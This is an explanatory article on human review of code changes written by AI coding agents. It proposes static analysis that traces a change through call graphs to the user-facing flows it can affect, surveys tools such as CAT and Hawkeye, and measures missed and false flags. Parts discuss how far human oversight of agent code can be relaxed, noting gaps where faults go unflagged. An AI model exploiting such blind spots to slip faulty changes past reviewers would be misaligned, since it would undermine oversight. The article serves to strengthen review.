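# Human review of AI-generated code changes: using static analysis to flag the user-facing flows a change affects

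## Code review, coding agents and user-facing flows

Code review is a check of a program change by someone other than its author before the change joins the shared code. For decades both were people, but AI systems now write many changes, faster than people can read them, so software teams have to decide where people should still look closely. One approach uses a program to analyze the code and work out which user actions, such as logging in, paying or opening a message, a change could alter. The program flags those actions for a person to review, and the rest of the change gets a quicker check.

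### What a reviewer sees

A *pull request* is a proposed set of code changes that an author submits for review. *About pull requests*, a guide from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes the usual process. The author edits a separate copy of the code, opens the pull request, discusses it with colleagues and revises it. Someone then *merges* it, accepting the changes into the shared code. Engineers at Meta call a pull request a "diff" and say "land" instead of "merge"; elsewhere, "diff" usually means the display of the changed lines.

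Reviewers spend most of their time in that display. It groups changes by file, with added lines in green with a plus sign and removed lines in red with a minus sign. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to examine one file at a time, comment on particular lines, mark each finished file as viewed, and then approve the pull request or request changes.

Suppose an online shop wants its stock import to read European price lists, in which "12,50" means twelve and a half. The function that turns text into a price used to delete commas, and the new version turns each comma into a decimal point. A reviewer sees one deleted line and one added line, and the added line matches the description of the change. But the shop's gift-card form calls the same function, so a customer who enters "1,250" now buys a card worth $1.25. The gift-card code isn't in the pull request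 because nobody changed it.

For reviewers who lack context, GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* suggests opening the whole file. That helps when the dependent code is in the same file, but here it is not. Reviewers had this problem before AI-generated code. In a survey of 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, published in 2013 in Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One explained that a small change in unfamiliar code often forces a reviewer "to read through much more code than that being reviewed".

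Reading file by file works tolerably when changes are small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016 and found a median size of 24 lines; about 90% of the changes touched fewer than ten files. At Salesforce, the business-software company, Appajodu and Boyapati reported in *Scaling Code Reviews* (January 2026) that AI tools had helped increase code volume by about 30%. Pull requests there regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, yet the time reviewers spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. They concluded that reviewers had stopped engaging with those changes, which is a reasonable reading, but they published no review times, and better tools could also shorten a review.

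### What review is for

Code review began as a meeting to find errors. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described the procedure at IBM. A moderator gathered the program's designer, its coder and a tester for sessions of at most two hours. One of them talked through every piece of logic while the group looked for errors, leaving solutions until afterwards. A complete inspection of operating-system code took about 90 to 100 person-hours, and few organisations could spend that much time on every change. Open-source projects began sending changes by email so that reviewers could read and reply when convenient. Web-based review tools and pull requests later made these exchanges more structured. Sadowski and colleagues found that half of all reviews at Google finished in under four hours, typically with one reviewer.

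As code review became less formal, developers used it for more purposes. Finding defects was still the main purpose for 44% of the Microsoft respondents, but 39% put improving the code first, meaning making it more readable and consistent. Smaller groups named sharing knowledge (8%), keeping the team aware of changes (9%) or shared ownership of the code (6%), which means that more than one person knows each part and feels responsible for it. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments, only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors. At Google, the employee who introduced review told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim had been code that other developers could understand. Of 44 Google engineers asked about a recent change of their own, two said that the reviewer had pointed out a bug.

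Counts of comments probably understate how much review improves quality. One Microsoft manager thought that having to explain code to peers improved it before any reviewer commented. The counts still matter for any scheme that sends reviewers only to selected parts of a change. Such a scheme helps them find defects, but a reviewer who reads only the code that affects checkout learns little about the rest of the system, so the team will have to spread that knowledge some other way.

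### Agents as authors and as reviewers

A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and submits pull requests with little or no human typing. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) describes it as a language model working in a loop, reading and writing files and running commands and tests until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. One example is the agent in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. A developer assigns it a bug report, it works in the background, and it asks the developer to review its pull request when it finishes.

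Joint responsibility gets complicated here because the developer who instructed the agent is also the natural reviewer. On GitHub, when a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so someone else has to review it.

Some of this review may come from an *automated reviewer*, an AI system that reads a pull request and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. A common one is Copilot code review, which a project can set to review new pull requests automatically. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended these automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a change that makes every review include an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. Administrators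 can also let Copilot approve pull requests itself, but this option is off by default.

There is open disagreement about how much human review agent-written code needs. Monperrus argues that mandatory review is unworkable because reviewers cannot keep up, and they approve long, plausible changes when the code looks right and the tests pass. He proposes that other agents check the code and that people step in only for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to answer. His argument relies on benchmarks and earlier studies, not a new experiment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely current rules differ. Guidelines from Debian, a Linux distribution, and OWASP, a software-security foundation, require human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM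 instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

Between those extremes, a team needs a way to choose what people look at. Meta's engineers, whose agents already write more code than colleagues can review, call this an attention allocation problem. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Meta that ranks the regions of a change by how much they need human scrutiny. The tool uses the changed lines, the author's description, the contents of the modified files and a set of coding rules. In the gift-card case, it might well have flagged the new comma rule, but the form that the rule breaks is in a file the tool doesn't read, so finding it requires searching the unchanged code.

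### Flows, entry points and static analysis

A *user-facing flow* is a sequence of steps a user takes to get something done in a product, such as choosing a gift card, typing an amount and paying. An *entry point* is the place in the code where a user's action or request first arrives, such as the function that runs when a customer presses "Buy". A single flow may pass through several entry points.

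*Static analysis* means deriving facts about a program from its text, without running it. Most programmers use it daily through checkers that warn about problems such as unused variables. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran three such checkers, ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep, on files before and after AI-written changes to see which problems each change had introduced or fixed. Tests, by contrast, run the program on inputs that somebody thought to try. If the shop has no test that types a comma into the gift-card form, every test can pass while the form is broken. Static analysis can still find the link between the form and the price function, because that link is in the program's text. *Change impact analysis* is the work of establishing which parts of a system a change may affect.

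### The pattern and its assumptions

Put together, these pieces give a way of dividing the work between people and machines. It has four steps:

1. An agent proposes a change. In the shop, it opens a pull request with the new comma rule.
2. A program computes which flows the change can reach. It starts from the changed function, finds the code that calls it, then the callers of that code, and continues until it arrives at entry points. One of these is the "Buy" button of the gift-card form, so the program puts a *flag* on the pull request, a notice naming the purchase of a gift card as a flow the change may affect.
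3. A person inspects the flagged flows, by reading the code along the way or by using the product.
4. The remaining code gets lighter checks, such as automated tests, static analysis, an automated reviewer and perhaps a quick skim. GitHub recommends running the tests and static analysis before anything else whenever AI has written the code.

Step 3 partly addresses Monperrus's complaint about rubber stamps. A reviewer who tries to buy a gift card is checking what the product does, so they can notice a wrong charge even if the code looks plausible. But the flag only identifies the flow, so a reviewer who types "50", gets a $50 card and moves on will miss the fault.

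Using static analysis to flag affected user-facing flows works only if the flags are accurate, reviewers act on them, and unflagged code is safe to skim. No single kind of study can test all three conditions.

In tool experiments, researchers measure the accuracy of flags without involving reviewers. They run the analysis on changes whose effects they already know and compare the flagged flows with the affected ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged flows that the change affects, and *recall* is the share of affected flows that the analysis flags. If a change affects five flows and the analysis flags ten, including four of those five, precision is 4/10, or 40%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. The six false flags waste reviewers' time, but the missed flow is the more dangerous error because the flags direct reviewers' attention to other flows.

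The most direct evidence on whether reviewers act on flags comes from experiments that show some reviewers where to look, give others no guidance, and count the defects each group finds. But participants know they are being watched and have no release deadline to meet. Work records (the logs of who commented on, approved or merged a pull request, and when) show how people review under ordinary pressure, but they rarely show why a reviewer passed over something, so researchers have to ask. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590, most of whom said that their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent. Such answers are good evidence of what reviewers find hard or useful, but weaker evidence of what they do.

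The assumption that unflagged code is safe to skim is the hardest to test, because by design nobody looks at that code closely. The evidence has to come from reverts and production incidents after the merge. A *revert* undoes a merged change, and a *production incident* is a failure in the live system that engineers trace to a change. An organisation can measure the risk by letting some changes through with lighter review and comparing their reverts and incidents with those of other changes. Case reports from organisations that relaxed their review rules show what teams were willing to stop reading, but without such a comparison they cannot show that skipping that code did no harm.

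Better analysis would not remove this risk entirely. The shop's nightly backup and the script that deletes expired accounts are not part of any user-facing flow, so even an analysis with perfect recall would not flag changes to them. A fault in either could destroy customers' data.

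## How static analysis traces a change to the flows it can affect

The search from changed code back to entry points relies on a map of which code depends on which. Parts of this method are old. *Impact Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Jönsson and Lindvall on predicting the consequences of software changes, describes a 1972 paper by Haney, who gave each pair of modules a probability that a change in one would force a change in the other. The chapter also cites a late-1990s study in which developers on an industrial project underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own list of what a change touches.

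In the online shop with the gift cards, the function `roundPrice` turns a calculated price into whole cents. It used to round half a cent up, but an agent's pull request makes it drop the fraction, so a $2.50 notebook at 5% off, which works out at $2.375, costs $2.37 instead of $2.38. Two functions call `roundPrice`. `cartTotal` adds up a cart for the cart page, checkout and the customer's invoice e-mail. `formatMoney` prepares amounts for the customer's order history and an admin report for staff.

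### From changed lines to changed functions

The analysis first parses each file in the pull request into a tree of classes, functions and statements, each with its start and end lines. It then finds the innermost function around each changed line. In the shop, the removed line and the added line are both inside `roundPrice`, so that is the only changed function.

Some changed lines are outside any function. If someone edits a tax rate at the top of a file, the change affects every function that reads the rate, so the map needs a separate entry for it. Similarly, a change to a package's published interface can affect every package that imports it. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (Jones, 2016) describes a tool that picks which tests to rerun after a change in Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems. For this reason, the tool distinguishes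 changes to a package's interface, to its body and to a single function.

Someone also has to decide which version of the program to analyze, since removed lines exist only in the old version and added lines only in the new one. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) presents katIA, a tool that analyzes the old version. When a change adds a function, katIA has nothing to match it with and returns an empty result. Often this does no harm, because some existing function has to call the new one, and that edit is in the pull request too. But when a subclass gains its own version of a function it used to inherit, existing calls run the new code without being edited. Building the map for both versions and combining them catches these cases, but takes about twice the computation.

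### Drawing the map

The basic map is a *call graph*, whose nodes are functions and whose edges show which function may call which. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) illustrates this with two drawing functions. `drawSquare` calls `drawLine`, so the graph has an edge from `drawSquare` to `drawLine`, and an error in `drawLine` can also make squares come out wrong.

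The program text does not always determine which function a call will run. If a shop has one version of `charge` for cards and another for vouchers, the version that runs when checkout calls `payment.charge()` depends on what the customer picked. *Class hierarchy analysis*, the usual solution, adds an edge in the call graph to every version that the class definitions allow. The analysis then traces a change to voucher payments back to every flow that takes a payment, including one that accepts only cards.

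Following only calls also misses effects that travel through data. Checkout might save an order's total that the order history page later reads, even though neither function calls the other. In the most detailed of the four graphs that Musco and colleagues compare, each field (a variable that belongs to an object or class) has its own node. A function that reads a field depends on the field, and the field depends on every function that writes it. The same idea works for a database column, but only if the tool can recognise the column's name in the queries that write and read it.

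Data edges matter for downstream effects too. Jones separates upstream effects, on code that calls the changed code, from downstream effects, on code that the changed code calls. Faulty checkout code might pass a wrong total to a correct function that saves orders. Tracing upstream from the checkout code finds the checkout flow, but the customer may first notice the wrong total in the order history, which the analysis can reach only through a data edge.

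Shared stores in user interfaces make tracing a change harder. *Context-Sensitive Pointer Analysis for ArkTS* (2026), a study of apps for the OpenHarmony operating system, gives the example of a button that creates an object containing a function and puts the object in a store. A different part of the screen takes the object out and calls the function. Existing tools for the platform either missed the function that runs or listed too many candidates.

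Other links run through a framework, the ready-made code that an application plugs into. In an application built on the Java framework Spring, for example, Spring passes login requests to the application's password check, and no line of the application itself makes that call. *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) uses rules to add these links. The rules assume that the framework behaves as documented, and the tool doesn't check the application's configuration, which could change that behaviour. The tool labels every result that rests on an added link, so a reader can treat those results with more caution. Each programming language needs its own small set of rules, and the tool skips languages that have none.

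The analysis also needs to cover templates. If the shop's order history page is an HTML file with a placeholder that calls `formatMoney`, a tool that parses only program files will miss the call. Where a tool cannot resolve individual functions, it can use imports to connect whole files, which takes little computation but is imprecise. If `roundPrice` shared a file with forty other helpers, a change to it would appear to affect every file that imports any of those helpers.

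### Walking backwards

With the map in place, the rest is a standard search. Let *V* be the set of nodes and *E* the set of edges, with an edge from *u* to *v* whenever *u* depends on *v*. Let *C* be the changed nodes, and write *v* ⇝ *c* if following zero or more edges leads from *v* to *c*. The nodes that the change can affect are

R(C) = { v ∈ V : v ⇝ c for some c ∈ C }

*Reverse reachability* finds the set R(C) of everything from which a path leads to the change C. The analysis flags each flow that passes through at least one entry point in R(C).

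Jones gives the usual procedure for computing such a set. The program starts with a list of the changed nodes. It takes a node off the list, looks up what depends on it, adds any of those nodes that haven't been on the list before, and repeats until the list is empty. Because it never adds a node twice, it finishes even when two functions call each other. In the shop, the search runs as follows.

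| Function taken from the list | Functions that call it | Entry point for |
|---|---|---|
| `roundPrice` | `cartTotal`, `formatMoney` | – |
| `cartTotal` | `showCart`, `placeOrder`, `sendInvoice` | – |
| `formatMoney` | `orderHistory`, `adminReport` | – |
| `showCart` | none | cart page |
| `placeOrder` | none | checkout |
| `sendInvoice` | none | none found |
| `orderHistory` | none | order history |
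| `adminReport` | none | admin report |

The search processes each function once and follows each edge once, here eight functions and seven edges. Its running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of functions plus edges, or O(|V| + |E|). A program with a million functions and ten million calls would need about 11 million steps, which would take a computer seconds. The number of changed functions hardly affects the running time, because they can all go on the list at the start. Jones's tool instead searches separately for each change and merges the results, which is simpler but repeats some work. Building the map takes longer than searching it, since the tool has to parse the whole program and work out where each call leads.

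Each branch of the search normally ends at an entry point, because nothing else in the program calls it. If something does call it, for example when a "buy again" button runs the ordinary checkout function, the search should record the entry point and continue to its callers.

The search flags the cart page, checkout, order history and the admin report, but not the invoice e-mail. It reaches `sendInvoice`, which calls `cartTotal`, but finds no route there and no code that calls the function, so from the map alone `sendInvoice` could be dead code. In fact, a line in a configuration file tells the shop's job scheduler to run it by name whenever a customer pays. A reviewer could check all four flagged flows carefully and still not look at an invoice.

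A tool could reduce this problem by listing every function where the search ran out of callers before reaching an entry point. The pull request would then show `sendInvoice` as unresolved. The list would still miss a gap lower down, at a function that has other known callers. Musco and colleagues describe a multiplication function that three others use. Two call it in the ordinary way, and the third uses *reflection*, which means looking up a function by its name while the program runs. The graph has no edge for that third call, so a search that starts from multiplication follows the other two callers and never visits the third. The tool wouldn't list multiplication, because the search found callers for it.

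### Starting, candidate and actual impact sets

Researchers compare the result of a search with the truth by means of three sets, which Jönsson and Lindvall take from Arnold and Bohner, the editors of a 1996 collection on the subject:

- The *starting impact set* contains the parts that the developer expects to change or has changed. In the shop it is `roundPrice`.
- The *candidate impact set*, also called the estimated set, contains the starting set and everything that the search adds to it. In the shop it has eight functions, which lead to four flows.
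- The *actual impact set* contains the parts that the change really affects.

For the shop's flows, the actual set depends on what each page shows. The cart, checkout, the invoice and the order history all show discounted prices, so all four can now be a cent lower. The admin report lists courier fees, which were in whole cents to begin with, and it looks the same as before. Li, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques*, give names to the two kinds of error:

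false positives = candidate set − actual set = { admin report }

false negatives = actual set − candidate set = { invoice e-mail }

Three of the four flags are right, and the search finds three of the four affected flows, so precision and recall are both 75%.

Studies differ in what they put in the actual set. Li and colleagues include the code that developers end up modifying, which suits someone planning a change. Musco and colleagues include the tests that fail after a change. Neither definition quite captures what a reviewer wants to know, which is which flows now behave differently, because a flow can change without anyone editing its code, and the shop may have no test for a price that ends in half a cent. Musco and colleagues also use "starting impact set" for everything a change could affect, so their candidate set lies inside the starting set, the reverse of Arnold and Bohner's scheme.

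### Finding the entry points

On a website, most entry points are *routes*. A route pairs an address with a *handler*, the function that responds to requests for that address. Some frameworks list all routes in one table. In others, such as the Python framework Flask, the programmer writes each address on the line above its handler.

Even within one framework, programmers can declare a route in several ways. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which describes a tool that looks for missing permission checks in web applications, notes that two applications rarely do it in the same way. Knowing that an application uses Flask narrows down which expressions to look for but doesn't fully determine them. The tool applies search patterns made for the application, drops duplicates and false matches, and reads the code around each match to determine the address and request type. If one declaration covers several request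 types, the tool splits it into one route for each. That would also help a reviewer, because viewing a cart and adding an item to it often share an address.

An address can also be split across several files. The shop's main file might send every request under `/admin` to a second file, where `/report` leads to `adminReport`, so the full address `/admin/report` doesn't appear anywhere in the code. *OOPS* (2026) presents a tool that generates documentation for web interfaces from their code. To handle split addresses, the tool represents any framework's routing as pairs of a path and a handler, which either answers the request or passes it to other handlers. It then links these pairs across files in a graph.

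Many sites build their browser interface from nested *components*, each with its own code. The route for `/orders` might point to a page component that contains a list, and the list contains rows that each call `formatMoney`. A component depends on the components inside it, much as a function depends on the functions it calls, so the search goes from the row to the list, then to the page and its address. If the shop shows the cart's total in a header on every page, the analysis will correctly flag every page when `cartTotal` changes, which doesn't help reviewers decide where to look.

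All of this works only if someone has programmed the analyser to recognise how a framework declares its entry points. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports that existing analysers do well with Flask and a similar framework, FastAPI, where routes are explicit, but often miss the entry points of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, a newer kind of software that offers tools to AI models. The study examined 200 MCP server projects by hand and found many different ways to register a tool, and current analysers mostly cover the simplest ones. When the search reaches an entry point that the analyser does not recognise, it raises no flag, just as with the shop's configuration file.

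### Crossing from the browser to the server

Suppose the shop releases a phone app that requests the cart from the server over the network. The code for the "Pay" button and the server's handler are then in separate programs, and a call graph of either program doesn't connect them. A search up from `roundPrice` would stop at the server's route. To reach the button, where the customer's action begins, it has to follow the network request back to the app.

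*The Microservice Dependency Matrix* (2023) describes how to find connections between *microservices*, small server programs that call one another. The method also works for an app and its server. The tool lists the addresses each program serves, with their request types, parameters and return types. It also lists the requests each program sends, which it finds by looking for functions from known networking libraries, and then matches the two lists. Matching is awkward because the server's code declares a type, such as a whole number, where the request contains a particular value or variable.

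The parts of an address may be scattered through the sending program. *Statically Checking Web API Requests in JavaScript* (2017) describes an example where one function builds an address from two fixed pieces of text and a variable, and another function sends the request. A text search for the full address finds nothing. The analysis follows the pieces from function to function and keeps the unknown part as a placeholder. For the shop, that would give `/cart/{cartId}/pay`, which matches the server route `/cart/{id}/pay` once the tool ignores the placeholder names.

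The connections a tool finds depend on how far it traces the values that make up a request. The Java tool behind *A Feature Dataset of Microservices-based Systems* (2024) substitutes variables and function results until only text is left, but it searches only the class that sends the request. If the server's name is a constant in a shared settings class, as it often is in well-organized code, the tool can get the connection wrong.

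A static search for addresses also finds requests that the app never sends. *Who you gonna call?* (2017) compared the addresses in the code of Android apps with those the apps contacted while running. Some of the extra addresses found by static analysis were useful, such as 28 on the company's server for the reading app Pocket that looked genuine but that the researchers could not trigger by using the app. Useless ones came from dead code in libraries, such as a Facebook login page that appeared in many different apps. In a flow analysis, addresses from dead code would become edges to features that the app doesn't have.

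An *interface schema*, a file that lists the name, inputs and outputs of every operation a server offers, can avoid much of this guesswork. Many teams generate the app's networking code from this file. The app might then call a function named `payForCart`, and because the server's handler has the same name, the tool can link the two. With some kinds of interface, every request goes to the same address, so the tool can only match requests to handlers by operation name.

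### Giving flows their names

The search produces a list of functions or addresses. An address like `POST /cart/{id}/pay` means little to a product manager or a reviewer from another team, so it must be matched to a named flow, such as "pay for a cart". The match is rarely one to one, because an entry point such as the login handler can belong to many flows.

The simplest source is a *manifest*, a list that the team keeps by hand. *Impact Analysis*, the guide to impact-gate, a tool that selects tests for a change, describes a file that assigns source file patterns to "route families", each representing a product feature such as messaging or settings. The tool follows dependencies backwards to add features that a change reaches indirectly, and marks these as transitive. It reports how certain each match is and which flows have no tests. A manifest uses names that people recognise, but someone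 has to update it. If a developer puts a new payment method in a folder that the manifest doesn't list, changes there won't raise a flag for checkout. The tool can draft the manifest by scanning folders, tests and server code, and can have a language model write descriptions of the flows.

Recorded tests can also supply names for flows. An *end-to-end test* operates the whole product as a user would, and its title often describes a flow, such as "customer buys a gift card". *End-to-End Test Coverage Metrics in Microservice Systems* (2023) finds a system's server addresses by static analysis, runs the tests, and reads from the logs which addresses each test used. This was meant to find addresses without a test, but the same records also show which flow an address belongs to. Jones's tool similarly records which functions each test runs. On IRONSIDES, an Ada program that translates internet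 names into addresses, it cut the number of test runs by 97%. Tests can't supply a name for a flow that has no test.

Usage analytics cover flows that nobody wrote a test for. Many products log events such as "checkout started" and "payment completed", and a team can name common sequences of these events as flows and link each flow to the addresses it passes through. The team can also count how many customers use each flow, but these counts alone are a poor guide to importance. Closing an account and requesting a refund are important flows, even though very few people use them on any given day.

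A language model can also suggest which flows a change affects without using the map. *RippleGUItester* (2026) describes a tool that gives a model a pull request's purpose and code changes and asks which user scenarios they may affect. The model names the scenarios in plain language, but it doesn't trace a path through the code that a reviewer could check.

### CAT: from Java functions to buttons

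*CAT* (Change-focused Android GUI Testing; Peng and Rajan, 2020) combines most of these steps for Android apps. It identifies the buttons and other screen elements that an update affects, then operates them automatically to look for faults. Flagging affected flows for reviewers would require the kind of tracing CAT uses to identify those elements.

An Android app consists of *Activities*, each of which is roughly one screen. A layout file lists the elements on the screen. To make an element respond to a tap, the programmer registers a *listener*, a function that Android calls when the tap happens. CAT takes as input the packaged app and a file naming the changed functions and classes. The developer supplies that file, so CAT does not map changed lines to changed functions itself.

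CAT builds its map in two stages. First, it uses two existing tools, FlowDroid and Soot, to extract the call graph of the app's Java code. It drops the direction of the edges, finds the listeners, and adds a node for each screen element with an edge to its listener. Second, it reads the list of Activities from the app's manifest and searches each Activity for the calls that load a layout file. The layout file shows which elements are on which screen. Peng and Rajan had to extend FlowDroid to include elements in layouts nested inside other layouts. The combined map links functions to listeners, listeners to screen elements, and screen elements to Activities. CAT then follows these links from the changed functions and collects every screen element it reaches.

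Their worked example is Amaze File Manager, where an update changed how the app compresses files. A longer version of the paper by Peng, Rajan and Cai, in *CAT*, shows the whole chain from the changed `compressFile` through four callers to the function that shows the compression dialog, then to a menu's "compress" item, and finally to the screen with that menu. One of the four callers belongs to a background service, which Android starts for the app, so even this short chain needs an edge that the framework supplies.

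Dropping the edges' direction is an odd choice because the search can then reach flows that never run the changed code. Suppose someone changes `cartTotal` in the shop but leaves `roundPrice`, which it calls, unchanged. A search that follows only callers flags the cart page and checkout. A search that ignores direction can also go down from `cartTotal` to `roundPrice`, back up to `formatMoney`, and on to the order history and the admin report, neither of which runs `cartTotal`. In a program whose functions are all connected, such a search would flag every screen. The search in the Amaze example moves only from a function to its callers, so CAT may restrict the search in practice, but the description of the algorithm does not mention a restriction.

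Peng and Rajan tried CAT on updates to 21 open-source apps, using lists of changed functions they compiled by hand from the developers' notes. CAT found the affected elements by static analysis alone in 18 apps. The other three create some of their elements while running, so CAT had to explore the running app to find them. The impact analysis took at most 30 seconds per app. The researchers checked the affected elements against the source code themselves and report that CAT identified them in every app.

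The trial suggests that CAT can connect listeners to screens, but it provides little evidence about tracing long chains of calls. In four of the apps, the update added a new element. In ten, it modified a screen, and CAT looked for the element that opens that screen. Only seven apps had changes to ordinary functions, where searching through callers matters most. The longer paper lists each change, and seven of the 21 were to the callback of a particular button, checkbox or similar control, one step away from the screen.

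For the second half, CAT and two general testing tools, DroidBot and DroidMate, each ran ten times on every app, sending 1,000 taps and other inputs per run. CAT operated the affected elements 69 times per app on average, compared with 5 for DroidBot and 3 for DroidMate. It first reached an affected element after 83 inputs, compared with 286 for DroidBot and 258 for DroidMate. A large gap was to be expected because the other two tools do not target changes. In Simple File Manager, none of the three could get past a screen that required entering the same new password twice. CAT got past it once the researchers provided the steps.

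CAT also found new bugs in two apps. World Weather crashed when the user tapped the button for changing a personal access key, and DroidBot found that crash too. BeeCount, an app for knitters, lost the text for a new project if the user edited it, opened the menu and then pressed "Save". DroidBot and DroidMate both pressed "Save" but missed the bug because they didn't do the other two steps first. A reviewer with a flag for that button could easily miss it too, so a flag would be more useful if it came with the steps that lead up to the changed code.

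### Other Android tools, and the problem of size

*QADroid* describes an earlier tool for manual testers that uses a similar map. It analyzes changes to code and other files, then shows testers which Activities, on-screen elements and user actions to check again. Over 1,006 releases of 50 open-source apps, it cut the number of Activities to test by 58% and the number of actions by 74%, compared with testing everything. These reductions don't show whether the tool found every affected screen, since missing some would make the reductions larger. According to Peng and Rajan, QADroid cannot handle elements that an app creates while running. Other tools they compare, Redroid and ReTestDroid, trace changes only through source code and don't connect them to the user interface.

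Reports conflict on whether CAT's analysis works for large products. The longer paper, whose third author works at TikTok's owner ByteDance, adds trials on TikTok and Huoshan, another video app. CAT needed at most two minutes for each, and the apps' developers confirmed that it had picked the right elements. (This version also raises CAT's average for the open-source apps from 69 interactions to 74, without explanation.) But when ByteDance engineers built a successor, they left CAT out of their comparison. *Hawkeye* reports that CAT's static analysis could not handle their large apps even on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. A similar tool, ATUA, failed on apps larger than 20 megabytes. Peng is the first author of all three papers, so the engineers are unlikely to have misjudged CAT through unfamiliarity. Feishu, the office app in the Hawkeye trial, is 184 megabytes and TikTok is 101,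 so the analysis may start to fail somewhere between those sizes. The search time grows linearly with the size of the graph, so building the graph is more likely to be the bottleneck.

Unlike CAT, Hawkeye gets its list of changed functions from the pull request automatically. It also doesn't use static tracing. Instead, ByteDance inserts a line into every function that reports when the function runs, and Hawkeye learns from past test sessions which taps lead to which functions. This works for an app of Feishu's size, but the record omits any function that no session has run. In a trial on 12 sets of changes to Feishu, with at most 200 inputs per changed function, Hawkeye ran at least half of the changed functions in only two of the sets.

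## Experiments on accuracy: missed flows and false flags

An analysis that traces a change to user-facing flows can miss a flow that the change affects, or flag one that behaves as before. Let *F* be the set of flagged flows and *A* the set of flows whose behaviour really changes. With bars for the size of a set,

precision = |F ∩ A| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ A| / |A|

For the new rounding rule in the online shop, precision and recall were both 3/4, because the search wrongly flagged the admin report and missed the invoice e-mail. If the order history listed items at full price, which is always in whole cents, the rule would change only the cart, checkout and invoice e-mail. The call graph and the four flags would stay the same, but precision would fall to 2/4 and recall to 2/3. The scores depend on how each flow uses the changed function, which a call graph doesn't record.

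Either score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. Flagging every flow gives a recall of 100%, but if the shop has 40 flows and three change, precision is under 8%. Researchers therefore often use the *F-score*, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2PR/(P + R), which is low when either is low. With a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/3, the F-score is 4/7, or 57%. It is a poor fit for flagging because it weights precision and recall equally, although a missed flow is worse than a false flag.

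### Why the search misses flows

Most misses come from connections that exist when the program runs but are hard to see in its source code. For example, a JavaScript program can build a function's name as it runs. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) gives the example `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`, which calls the function stored under `MyPhone`. The call graph builder they studied leaves out the edge for this call. In the web applications they tested, such lookups caused 70% of the edges still missing after they extended the tool to cover more built-in functions. The programs computed the names in many different ways, so no single fix would have recovered most of these edges.

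Python programs often store a class or function in a variable and call it later. For example, the terminal recorder asciinema registers a class for each subcommand, as in `set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)`. A later line, `args.cmd(...)`, creates an instance of the class for the subcommand the user typed. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) found that Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, missed the calls from that line to the playback and recording commands.

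Reflection causes similar trouble in Java. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example in which one line sets `className = "Target"` and the next calls `Class.forName(className)`. The analysis framework OPAL resolves such a lookup only if the class name is written directly in the call, so it misses the later call to a function of `Target`.

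An *event bus* passes messages between parts of a program that don't call each other. The shop's checkout might run `bus.emit("order.paid", order)`, while the code for loyalty points registers itself at start-up with `bus.on("order.paid", addPoints)`. A search from `addPoints` reaches the start-up code but not the checkout. Asciinema has a queue that works in much the same way. The recorder adds a notification to the queue, and a separate worker removes it and sends it.

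The search missed the invoice e-mail because of names in configuration files. Such names also matter for programs with plugins. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) found in *Names Are All You Need* that a tool for choosing tests often overlooked affected tests in the Python checker Pylint, because Pylint loads plugins by name while it runs. Some tools add support for one kind of configuration at a time. For example, DIRTS, described in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), reads the annotations that tell Java frameworks such as Spring which classes to connect, and adds those connections to its graph.

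A *feature flag* is a switch that turns part of a product on or off, and is unrelated to the flags on a pull request. If a pull request changes `"expressCheckout": false` to `true` in a settings file, customers get a different checkout, but no function has changed, so the search has no starting point. If someone flips the switch on a dashboard instead, there is no pull request to analyze.

Database contents can also determine which code runs. The shop might store the name of a payment function for each country and call it with `handlers[row.handler](order)`. The code then doesn't show that German customers pay through `payByInvoice`, so static analysis may not flag their checkout when that function changes.

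Other services are often in separate repositories, so a call graph of the shop alone can't show whether a change breaks them. For example, if an agent renames the field `total` to `amount` in the shop's order data, a refund service that still reads `total` will fail. External libraries cause the same problem when they call back into a program. In the documentation generator Sphinx, only the library docutils calls the function `dispatch_visit`. Wang and colleagues' tool doesn't analyze library code, so it missed an affected test.

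Style sheets contain no functions, but a rule such as `.banner { position: fixed; bottom: 0 }` can put a banner over the "Pay" button on small phones. Customers then can't pay, even though every function in the checkout works as before.

### Why the search raises false flags

Most false flags are for flows that call a changed function but behave as before. The admin report calls the new `roundPrice`, but only on amounts that don't need rounding. In other cases the flow ignores the changed result, or the changed line is in a branch that the flow never takes. If an agent only renames a variable inside `roundPrice`, the search raises the same four flags, all of them false.

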